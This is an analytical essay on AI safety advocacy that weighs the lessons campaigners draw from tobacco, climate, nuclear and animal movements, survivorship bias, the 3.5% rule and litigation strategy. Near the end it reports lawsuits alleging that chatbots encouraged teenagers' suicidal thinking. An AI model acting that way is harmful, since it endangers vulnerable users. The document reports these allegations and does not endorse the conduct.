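# Where Analogies with Past Movements Fail for AI Safety Advocacy

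## The past movements that AI safety campaigners cite

AI safety advocacy is the effort to get governments, companies and the public to take the dangers of artificial intelligence seriously and act on them. Part of it concerns catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because the systems act against human wishes. The concern is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Nobody has campaigned against quite this danger before, so campaigners look for lessons in older campaigns, above all those over tobacco, climate change, nuclear weapons, nuclear power and farmed animals. A past campaign used as a model is a reference movement.

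Most movements contain both insiders and outsiders. Insiders use their expertise and access to persuade officials and companies, by briefing legislators, drafting rules or taking jobs in the companies. Outsiders press the same people through protest, publicity, boycotts and votes. Disagreements about which past movement to copy are often about how much of each approach AI safety needs.

### From insiders to public campaigning

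Until 2023, AI safety was deliberately kept almost entirely to insiders. Many in the field feared that public attention would itself start a race to build dangerous systems, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. The insiders' gains included President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024, according to Alys Key's November 2025 Transformer article, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* These gains proved fragile, as President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act.

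Public campaigning started small. In 2023 Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which wants a binding international treaty to halt development of the most capable systems, and only a handful of people came to its first protest that May. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, explain why they went public, recalling that a member of the European Parliament told them in Brussels that she agreed but could not act without public support. In 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies. By April 2026 an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley was supporting social media creators, some of them former climate activists, who made content about AI's effects on society (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Turnout at protests still varies. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez,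 2026) reports about two dozen people at that rally, while *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (Anews, 2026) reports that hundreds marched on Downing Street in November.

Partway through this shift, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, published a report on the state of the campaign. *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) described most advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". According to an AI-generated abstract of the report, the civil-society response was small, mostly in the Global North, and split between people working on present harms and those working on extinction. The abstract puts civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1% of global AI funding, though that figure reflects the size of AI investment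 as much as campaigners' lack of money.

The group also published *Where is the AI safety movement?* in Waging Nonviolence. The article names five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political system open to change. In June 2025, AI fell short on most of them. On grievances, the group thought people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". That judgement soon became outdated. By April 2026, Transformer could cite an NBC News poll in which American voters' net view of AI was worse than their net view of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

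Some people in the field think that turning to the public is a mistake. In his September 2025 essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht predicts that a popular movement would escape its founders' control and push bad proposals. He counts expert credibility among the field's best assets and thinks a clumsy mass campaign could squander it. If he is right, AI safety advocates should not copy any outsider campaign.

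### Four reference movements

**Tobacco.** The anti-smoking campaign targeted cigarette makers and a habit that about 45% of American adults had in the mid-twentieth century. Doll and Hill published their British study of smoking and lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General officially stated the causal link in 1964, but the industry fought on for another thirty-four years, according to Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* (2026). Campaigners won higher taxes, limits on promotion, smoke-free public places and lawsuits that recovered healthcare costs for the states. By 2021 the share of smokers had fallen to 16%, according to Faunalytics' *Learning From The Anti-Smoking Movement To Help Animals*. AI campaigners mostly take this history as a warning about experts captured by industry. In *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*, the journalist Sirota writes that Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded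 the Future of Life Institute, sent him a paper by researchers at Toronto and Harvard that compares how technology firms cultivate academics with how cigarette firms did.

The climate movement targets the burning of fossil fuels. Scientists began to see a potentially serious problem in the 1950s, the first World Climate Conference met in 1979, and governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Mass protest came late, with Greta Thunberg's school strike in 2018 and Extinction Rebellion's blockades in London in 2019. AI campaigners draw contradictory lessons from this history. The writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that "panic, lobbying, and outrage" work. In the same year, Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* called panic a poor strategy and recommended patience, hopeful messages and slow relationship-building. Felix de Simone,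 an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that he had learned never to let an industry set the narrative. In a 2026 essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner regrets the movement's reliance on fear, which in the writer's experience bred denial and helplessness. The climate movement used patient and angry approaches at the same time, so its record alone can't show which was effective.

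**Nuclear weapons and nuclear power.** The movements against nuclear weapons and nuclear power were separate. Opponents of the bomb campaigned from the 1940s through the test-ban debate of the 1950s to the nuclear freeze of the 1980s. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended atmospheric tests by the countries that joined it. Opposition to reactors grew strong in the 1970s, and Germany closed its last plants in 2023 after decades of protest. Social Change Lab cites the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as the kind of event that strengthens an existing movement. A reader responding to Leicht recalled that scientists who sought a test ban as insiders had to accept nuclear deterrence to get a hearing, and that equally credentialed scientists then testified against them.

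**Farmed animals.** Campaigners against factory farming have organised since the 1970s. They have won pledges from food companies and, in California, Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018 and which sets minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves. Mercy For Animals' *Fight over smoking case study* (2022) draws lessons for the movement from the tobacco fight, including that more institutions get involved as advocates add reasons for treating a practice as controversial. PauseAI sees the animal movement as a warning. Da Rui and Fournes class it as an ally movement, whose members stand up for others who cannot easily do so themselves, and argue that movements of people defending their own interests do better. They therefore want people to see AI as a threat to themselves as well as to future generations. They offer no evidence for this pattern. Their colleague Joseph Miller,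 who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from his favourite example, the abolition of the British slave trade, which is evidence against the pattern because Britons who had never been slaves did much of the campaigning.

### What researchers do with the nuclear comparison

Campaigners tend to cite a movement in a sentence or two, but researchers have examined the nuclear comparison at length. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. These works cover the uncertain early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, treaties and international agencies, and domestic safety regulation, but they hardly discuss protest. "Nuclear" may therefore refer to physicists in 1939 considering whether to keep fission research secret, Cold War deterrence, inspections by the International Atomic Energy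 Agency, or the insurance rules that cover a reactor accident. Earlier studies focused on the 1940s, while recent ones more often look at later treaties and regulators. Hatz suspects that the most relevant precedent may change faster than scholars can publish.

Even writers who cite the same episode disagree about it. On wartime secrecy, Grace found that Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before the war had limited or ambiguous success. Ord concluded from the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project that no AI developer should postpone safety work in the belief that secrecy will preserve its lead. Writers also disagree about the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the war to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues read its failure as proof that rivals will reject any scheme that freezes one country's advantage. Emery-Xu and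 colleagues revive the idea of international control from the report behind the plan, because they think AI may need something as ambitious.

Hatz does not see this variety as a weakness. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with thousands of uses, that private firms lead its development, and that no disaster like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. She accepts these differences but replies that many authors use the analogy in ways that don't require a close likeness. Some borrow vocabulary. For example, one proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening its AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings about what fails, or for a precedent that makes a radical proposal sound less absurd.

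That defence holds for the uses she names. But her sample probably leans towards those uses, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without recommending anything for AI, and works that reject the comparison outright are likely to be among them. Campaigners also usually want more than vocabulary. They want a tactic that worked once to work again, and Hatz grants that direct transfer requires close similarity. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) is harsher about analogies. It describes an "analogy trap" in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, and each label reveals some features of AI and hides others. It proposes treating certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society alongside people, states and enterprises. This is also a comparison, which suggests that comparisons are hard to avoid.

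### Testing a borrowed tactic

Since campaigners will go on comparing, they need a way to tell a sound comparison from a poor one, and it has to work on particular tactics, because "the climate movement" or "the nuclear case" is too large to be right or wrong about. The test has four steps:

1. State the mechanism by which the tactic worked in the original case.
2. List its preconditions, the facts about that case without which it would not have worked.
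3. Check whether AI supplies each of them.
4. Look for a past case that lacked the same precondition, and see what happened there.

The last step helps prevent giving up too early. If another movement won without the missing condition, the condition mattered less than it seemed, or something else can replace it.

Bans on smoking in public places are a simple example. Cigarette companies defended smoking as the consumer's own choice, which worked while smoking seemed to harm only smokers but failed after research on second-hand smoke. According to Faunalytics' account of 1964 to 2000, the research recast smoking as a threat to others, and advocates turned attention to children and non-smokers, who had not chosen the risk. This change required victims other than the smoker and a harm that was already happening and that scientists could measure. It helped that anyone in a smoky room could see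 and smell the cause, and that the remedy was easy, since a smoker could step outside.

Some present harms of AI fit the analogy with secondhand smoke rather well. A woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic deepfake never chose the product, and she can say so. Catastrophic AI risk fits badly. Everyone would be a bystander, including users and developers, but the harm has not happened, scientists cannot measure a person's exposure to it, and nobody can smell it as they can smoke. There is also no equivalent of sending smokers outside, because a system that escaped human control in one country could endanger people in all of them.

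Human cloning is relevant to the fourth step because governments moved against it when there was no cloned child to point to. Many countries banned reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Da Rui and Fournes note that this happened without a strong political constituency behind it. So a prohibition does not always need a visible victim. But cloning also had no large industry or millions of customers. In the tobacco case, harm to bystanders defeated the argument that adults may choose for themselves. Cloning's opponents never faced that argument on anything like the same scale, but AI's critics do. They can answer it by citing harm to bystanders from deepfakes, but for catastrophic risk they will need a different answer.

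A borrowed tactic can fail this test in three ways, and they call for different responses.

Internal documents ruined the tobacco companies' credibility because they contradicted what the companies told the public. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953, and decided to call for more research, with AI companies that advertise future dangers themselves. Campaigners who plan to expose a denial by AI companies will therefore have less to expose. They may still find other secrets, but revealing those may not ruin the companies' credibility as the tobacco documents did.

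Sometimes a condition that a past movement's tactics depended on is also present for AI, but weaker. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's varied tactics hold together because its members agree on the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. Many people are unhappy about AI, including Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and people who fear extinction, but they agree little on what should be done. A campaigner in this position can use a similar mix of tactics and expect less from it, or first work on building agreement about a goal.

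Sometimes the story about the past movement is wrong. Waging Nonviolence says activists forced cities like San Francisco to ban facial recognition by rallying around Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after the technology misidentified him. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before police arrested Williams in January 2020. His case may well have helped campaigns elsewhere, but it cannot have caused that ban. An organiser who looked for a similar case involving AI because of this account would be trying to repeat something that didn't happen.

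## The bias in choosing successful movements as models

A campaigner can get the history of a past movement right and still draw the wrong lesson from it, because people mostly study the movements that won. Many people have heard of the campaign against the slave trade, but hardly anyone remembers the leagues and petitions that failed. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons from successes alone because people have forgotten the failures or never examined them. It can undermine the first step of the test described above, since a mechanism that seems to explain a victory may also have been present in many defeats.

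### Why winners alone are not enough

Suppose 100 campaigns try to change a law and 20 of them win. A researcher studies only the winners and finds that 18 of the 20 held a mass march in the capital. The researcher can't tell from this whether the next campaign should march without also checking how many of the 80 losing campaigns did.

If 20 of 100 campaigns won and 18 of those winners marched, the value of marching still depends on how many of the 80 losers marched. If 90% of them did, then 90 campaigns marched and 18 of those won (20%). Two of the ten that didn't march also won (20%), so marching doesn't predict success. If only 45% of the losers marched, then 18 of the 54 marching campaigns won (33%), compared with two of the other 46 (about 4%). If 95% of the losers marched, the marching campaigns did worse than the rest, with 19% of them winning against 33%. The 20 winners look the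 same in all three cases, so a researcher couldn't find out which case is true by studying them further.

Even if 33% of the campaigns that march win and only 4% of the others do, marching may not work. Suppose that half of the 100 campaigns are rich and half are poor, that the rich ones win 40% of the time whatever they do, and that the poor ones always lose. Marches cost money, so 45 of the rich campaigns hold one and only nine of the poor ones do. Among the rich, 18 of the 45 marchers win and two of the five non-marchers win, which is 40% in both groups. Adding the poor campaigns gives 18 wins among 54 marchers (33%) and two among 46 non-marchers (4%). The researcher therefore needs data on failed campaigns, and also needs to compare campaigns that were alike in other ways.

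Some failures are especially hard to find because no campaign ever formed. *Movement Emergence and Success* describes research on 20 communities that faced risky projects, where scholars would expect protest. Only one produced a movement, which was short-lived and tame. It accounted for 24 of the 28 protests the researchers found. Someone who chose cases from reports of protest would probably have studied that community and missed most of the other nineteen.

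### Studies that include failures

The sociologist William Gamson tried to deal with this problem in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He followed 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, aiming for a representative sample of challengers, whether or not they had won. According to *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994), Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It won new advantages if the people it claimed to represent gained something during the challenge or afterward. Gamson called winning both "full response" and winning neither "collapse", though a group could also win only one of the two.

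Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. So did groups that offered members a personal benefit for taking part, and groups that were centralised, bureaucratic and free of factional splits. Groups that used violence also tended to succeed, while groups that suffered it tended to fail. In studies of strikes from the same period, violence was associated with failure in Italy and the United States but with success in France.

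Gamson published his data, and other researchers drew different conclusions from the same 53 groups. Steedly and Foley, using statistical methods that weigh several factors at once, confirmed that unity and limited goals went with success. They also found that groups did better with more allies and worse if they tried to displace their opponents. Goldstone, who disputed several of Gamson's choices, found that organisation and tactics had no effect and that broad national crises mattered instead. Frey and colleagues then tried three versions of the data, one of them with Goldstone's changes, and again found that factional splits and attempts to displace opponents hurt. Those two findings have the best support. But many of the 53 groups were trade unions, the study ends in 1945, and one group's success may have depended on another's, as Zelditch pointed out. If Goldstone is right, campaigners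 may gain nothing by copying the tactics of successful groups.

Activists are more likely to know the work of the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the first chapter of their book, counts a campaign as a success only if it achieved its full goal within a year of its peak and caused the result itself. The Greek resistance to the Nazi occupation, for example, doesn't count as a full success, because the occupiers left as a result of the Allied victory.

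Their data include failures, and about one nonviolent campaign in four failed completely. But they found violent and nonviolent campaigns in different ways. The violent ones came mainly from databases of wars and insurgencies, one of which only includes conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths. They drew the nonviolent ones from the literature on nonviolent movements, checked them against encyclopedias and a bibliography, and then asked experts what was missing. A peaceful campaign that the police broke up in its second week may leave no record, so it is easier to overlook than a failed uprising that killed a thousand people. They acknowledge this problem, and reply that many violent campaigns that were defeated early are missing as well.

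Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much the gap could matter by adding failed nonviolent campaigns to one of the book's main statistical models, which covers the 134 campaigns with complete information. He based the additions on 28 real failures that the model had left out because some facts about them were missing, and he estimated those facts statistically. Over 10,000 repetitions, adding a single failure was usually enough to make the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant. There is some reason to think that such failures exist, because Fabrice Lehoucq had earlier listed 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

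The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the original finding had only just passed a lenient test of significance, so a small change was enough to make it fail. Chenoweth and Stephan had also run a more extreme check, adding half as many imaginary failures as there were violent campaigns, and violence still didn't do better in a simple comparison. Dworschak warns against concluding that civil resistance doesn't work. He finds that the data can't settle whether it works better than violence. If the largest collection of campaigns is this sensitive to one missing failure, a campaigner generalising from five favourite movements should be very cautious.

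### The 3.5% rule

The same dataset produced the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has withstood a challenge in which 3.5% of its population took part in a single peak event, such as a mass demonstration. Chenoweth presented it in a 2013 TEDx talk. Extinction Rebellion adopted it, and *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* criticises the group's use of it from a sympathetic position. After Donald Trump's second inauguration, the figure spread again through social media, newsletters and podcasts, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Part of its appeal is that it gives organisers a target, which Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) puts at 11 million people for the United States.

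The 3.5% rule concerns campaigns to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. Chenoweth has cautioned that it may not apply to reform movements with other goals, according to Commons Library, an online collection for activists. Technology policy is one such goal, and the reasons large crowds bring down governments mostly don't apply to it. A ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials to obey orders, and some of them refuse when a large share of the country is protesting, perhaps because their relatives are in the crowd. An AI company can keep training a model while a crowd stands outside. A government that wants to restrain the company has to write, pass and enforce a law, and may have to persuade other governments to do the same. It is also unclear which population should supply the 3.5%, since the danger is global and only a few countries are home to the leading developers.

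The 3.5% figure is also a poor target for the campaigns it does describe. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth calls it a descriptive statistic and notes that most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached it. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 passed 6% and failed. Movements that did reach 3.5% usually had much wider support already, so their turnout partly reflected strength they had built in other ways. Chenoweth adds that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once organisers aim for the threshold. Past success rates may also be out of date, since the Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* reports that nonviolent democracy movements have recently succeeded much less often. In Britain, 3.5% would be about 2.4 million people, and the London march described earlier drew hundreds. AI campaigners don't need to take that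 gap as proof that they can't win, or make closing it their strategy.

### Case studies written for advocates

Gamson, Chenoweth and Stephan wrote for scholars. Other researchers have collected cases specifically to advise campaigners, and their methods differ a good deal.

Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to extend moral concern to more beings, drew on five of its own movement studies and several by other researchers. Some of the movements achieved a lot, such as antislavery, and others achieved less, such as Fair Trade and the American prisoners' rights movement, so the collection is much better than a list of victories. The institute scored each movement on institutional change, individual behaviour, public opinion and acceptance by the institutions it targeted, and averaged the scores to measure success. It also estimated how much of their resources the movements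 had spent on different tactics, then calculated Spearman correlations, which show whether movements that rank high on one measure also rank high on another.

More successful movements tended to put more into education and less into campaigns against companies. But the scores are one person's impressions, and someone who already knows that antislavery won may unconsciously give its tactics more credit. With so few movements and so many pairs of variables, some correlations will appear by chance. The movements also faced different tasks. Fair Trade campaigners had to work with companies because they were trying to change what shops sold, while abolitionists could ask Parliament to outlaw a trade. The negative correlation may therefore have little to do with whether pressure on companies works.

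One pattern the institute found across its cases is that campaigns do better when credible professionals speak up before the general public joins in. In its account, members of Parliament led the British abolitionists' committee, and some of the first antislavery advocacy took place in the courts, before mass mobilisation began. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the same movement, which shows how easily one famous case can encourage both insiders and outsiders. The institute advises against putting much weight on any single case.

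By contrast, AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (2024) studies American environmentalism mainly for what went wrong. Familiarity with the movement's history was part of the reason for choosing it. Environmentalism once had support in both parties but became one of the country's most partisan issues, which *Advice for Activists* attributes partly to the movement's own decisions. Environmentalists allied with Democrats without courting rising Republicans, and their organisations took positions on unrelated issues. Supporters of climate policy also lost fights over badly designed measures, including a 1993 energy tax. Its advice to AI safety advocates is to seek allies in both parties and avoid commitments on other issues.

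Studying a failed movement doesn't remove the bias, because a researcher who looks only at failures can't tell whether successful movements made the same mistakes. Some movements may have taken positions on many issues and still kept broad support. AI Impacts partly addresses this problem by comparing American environmentalism with its own bipartisan past in the 1980s and with countries where the issue stayed less partisan. Those comparisons support the claim that partisanship was avoidable, but they are less useful for identifying which mistake caused it. AI Impacts warns against learning too much from one case, and says that wider research on movements supports much of the advice.

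Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI activism* (2023) is the collection closest to the subject of AI. Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI in who was building them, how much money and strategic value was at stake, and why people wanted to stop them. For each case Harrison estimated the influence of protest, defined as the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them:

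| Outcome | Estimated influence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
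| First national bans on ozone-destroying CFCs | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These figures look more exact than they are. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case and has taken part in AI protests, and discloses both. Historians also disagree about some of the outcomes, including how far the nuclear freeze movement moved Reagan. The first version of the definition subtracted the probability without protests from 100%, as if the protests had made the outcome certain. If protests had raised the chance of a ban from 60% to 65%, their effect would have been calculated as 40 percentage points instead of five. Harrison corrected the definition after a reader pointed out the error, but nobody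 can observe what would have happened without the protests, and another reader of the same history could reasonably choose very different ranges.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Harrison wanted cases where protest might have helped to restrain a technology, and set aside those where it played little part. In every row of the table, somebody held the technology back, at least partly or for a time. Readers can't use the table to estimate how often protest works, because it leaves out the protests that changed nothing.

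### Other causes and mistaken goals

Even a researcher who includes failures can credit a movement with a result that had other causes. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* points out that interest groups, public opinion, the media and political parties all influence political change alongside movements. The SPICE case shows how hard it is to separate these influences. British researchers planned to test equipment that might one day spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. They postponed the test on 26 September 2011. The ETC Group, which campaigns on the risks of new technologies, published an open letter against the test later that day, so the letter can't have caused the postponement. But expected opposition had played some part in the decision, which is why Harrison gives protest some credit. When the team cancelled the test the following April, its lead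 scientist cited a conflict of interest over a patent. In the CFC case, the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits once it saw that it could profit from substitutes.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook what a movement achieved. In the 1930s the Townsend movement demanded $200 a month for every American aged 60 or over. It never got that, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which brought old people substantial gains. A researcher who records only whether a movement got what it asked for would count it as a failure.

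A campaign can also succeed in pursuing the wrong goal. Germany's anti-nuclear movement achieved its goal, but coal and gas plants supplied some of the electricity that the reactors would have produced. People who worry most about air pollution and climate change often consider the victory a mistake. Critics of the European campaign against genetically modified crops see its success similarly.

Campaigners can learn some strategy from people whose goals they reject, since a well-organised coalition is worth studying whatever it wants. But some tactics win because they frighten politicians into acting before anyone has checked the claim, and those work about as well for a bad proposal as for a good one. AI safety advocates need policies that lower catastrophic risk. A pause that merely moved the same work to less careful developers would count as a campaign victory without lowering that risk.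 Leicht fears that a popular movement would push bad proposals and win this kind of victory.

### What the cases can show, and a fairer sample

Defenders of case studies can fairly say that one success refutes the claim that something never happens. Harrison was answering Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, who argued in *The Coming Wave* that powerful technologies spread by default and that attempts to hold them back rarely last. That argument has its own survivorship problem, because people remember the technologies that spread, and one that a government or company abandoned can look in hindsight as if it was never going to work. A few genuine cases of restraint show that it can hold despite commercial and strategic pressure. They can also suggest tactics that a campaigner hadn't considered. Sentience Institute argues that weak evidence is worth using when there is little else.

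But showing that something is possible does not show that it is likely, which matters for the fourth step of the test. If one movement won without a certain precondition but twenty others without it lost, a campaigner who lacks it should still worry.

To estimate how likely restraint is, researchers would need a list that they drew up without regard to how each story ended. They might take every technology about which scientists or public bodies raised a serious alarm in a given period, including those that nobody protested against. They would decide in advance what counts as an attempt at restraint and how long restraint has to last, and they would ask different people to score the tactics and the outcomes. The list would need cases of all four kinds:

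| | Restrained, at least for a time | Not restrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Organised protest** | Outdoor geoengineering tests; German nuclear power | Textile machinery in the 1810s; engineered nanoparticles |
| **Little or no mass protest** | Human reproductive cloning; Project Plowshare | The hydrogen bomb |

Harrison's table consists almost entirely of successful movements, but restraint can also happen for other reasons. Project Plowshare was an American plan to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals. The government abandoned it mainly because of rising costs and poor commercial prospects.

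Some attempts to resist a new technology failed. In the 1810s English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their trades. The government sent troops and hanged some of them, and manufacturers kept mechanising. Eminent insiders failed too. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.

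The third failure was the ETC Group's call in the early 2000s for a moratorium on engineered nanoparticles, which governments didn't impose. The group later opposed SPICE, and the researchers cancelled it. SPICE was a small university project with no customers, while nanoparticles already had manufacturers in several countries and buyers for their products. Frontier AI is much closer to nanoparticles in this respect, so a campaigner who studied only SPICE would probably expect too much from an open letter.

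## Campaigning about a catastrophe that has no victims yet

When the ETC Group called for a moratorium on engineered nanoparticles, it couldn't point to anyone the particles had made ill. Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk are in a similar position. AI has already harmed people, but nobody has died in the kind of disaster these campaigners most want to prevent, and an extinction would leave no survivors to campaign. Most of the movements they copy either had victims from the start or found some later.

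### What victims do for a movement

When a harm has already happened, victims or their families can testify about it. In September 2025, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, who blame chatbots for the suicides of their teenage sons, told a US Senate subcommittee what had happened to their families. Experts can testify about a future catastrophe, but only about what they expect. A senator can dispute a forecast more easily than a parent's account of a death, and a company can usually find another expert who expects something else.

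Movements also recruit from among the people harmed. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, and other bereaved parents joined her. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an American advocacy group, told Transformer that left-wing organisers put the most affected people at the centre because those people will fight the hardest. Catastrophic AI risk threatens everyone, so no group has a stronger reason than the rest to campaign against it.

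Victims also give a campaign images. A Californian anti-smoking advertisement from the 1990s showed Debi Austin, who had lost her larynx to cancer, smoking through the hole in her throat. Advocates who warn of a future catastrophe have to use fiction instead, and there is some evidence that it works. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a 2023 experiment in which members of an online panel read short stories about AI, and the vividness of the stories affected their concern. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, warns that films have already taught people to associate an AI takeover with killer robots and superhero villains.

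Finally, victims can sue, and in the tobacco case this mattered enormously.

### From sick smokers to the 1998 settlement

American smokers sued cigarette companies from the 1950s onwards and almost always lost, largely because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the widower of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but it put 80% of the blame on her, and an appeals court overturned the award. Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, found a way round this problem in 1994, and other states followed him. The strategy had five steps:

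1. Smoking made people ill, and doctors could document the illness.
2. States paid to treat the poorer patients through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. They had therefore lost money of their own, and no company could argue that Mississippi had chosen to smoke.
3. Since the states had claims that courts would hear, their lawyers could use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Minnesota's lawyers obtained tens of millions of pages.
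4. The documents showed that the companies had privately known much more about cancer and addiction than they admitted in public.
5. The companies settled rather than face one jury after another. Four states made separate deals, and in November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay the other 46 about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and put their documents online.

A future catastrophe can't supply the first step, and the others depend on it. A US federal court will normally hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered an injury or is about to, and a negligence claim requires harm that has already happened. Someone who fears that next year's model will escape human control has no injury to show a judge, so a lawyer can't use the case to obtain the developer's internal safety reports. Waiting for the injury wouldn't help either, because there would be no court after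 an extinction, and after a lesser catastrophe a court couldn't take more than the company owns, which would be trivial compared with the damage.

Campaigners have sometimes won in court over harm that lay mostly in the future. In 2019, in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied on human rights law and on a scientific consensus that governments had endorsed. AI campaigners have no comparable consensus about the probability of catastrophe. The Dutch case was also against a state, so it didn't make any company disclose its files.

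Legislators can also remove the need for an injured plaintiff. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that doesn't comply, even if nobody has been hurt. Such a law is probably the best replacement for the missing first step, but campaigners need political power to get one passed, whereas Mississippi could sue under laws it already had.

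Unlike a future catastrophe, present harms give courts an injured plaintiff. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI compressed safety testing of the model he used into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

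The allegation about testing matters to people who worry about catastrophe, because a company that cuts short its tests for one danger may cut them short for others. If the case reaches a full trial, jurors could see how OpenAI made the decision, but it may not get that far. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, and a private settlement normally ends discovery. The tobacco settlement made documents public because the states insisted on it. A grieving family has less power to insist and good reasons to want the case over.

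### How much a named victim adds

Charities and campaigners often assume that people respond much more to one named victim than to a large anonymous group. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. If the effect is strong, AI safety advocates are at a serious disadvantage.

The best-known evidence comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity that fights hunger in Africa. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. People who received both gave $1.43. In another experiment, with about 120 participants, teaching people that donors tend to give more to identifiable victims made them give less to the girl and no more to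 the anonymous victims.

Later research found a much smaller effect. Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, or a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between people who saw an identified victim and people who didn't. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when researchers asked for money and showed a photograph of a single child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need.

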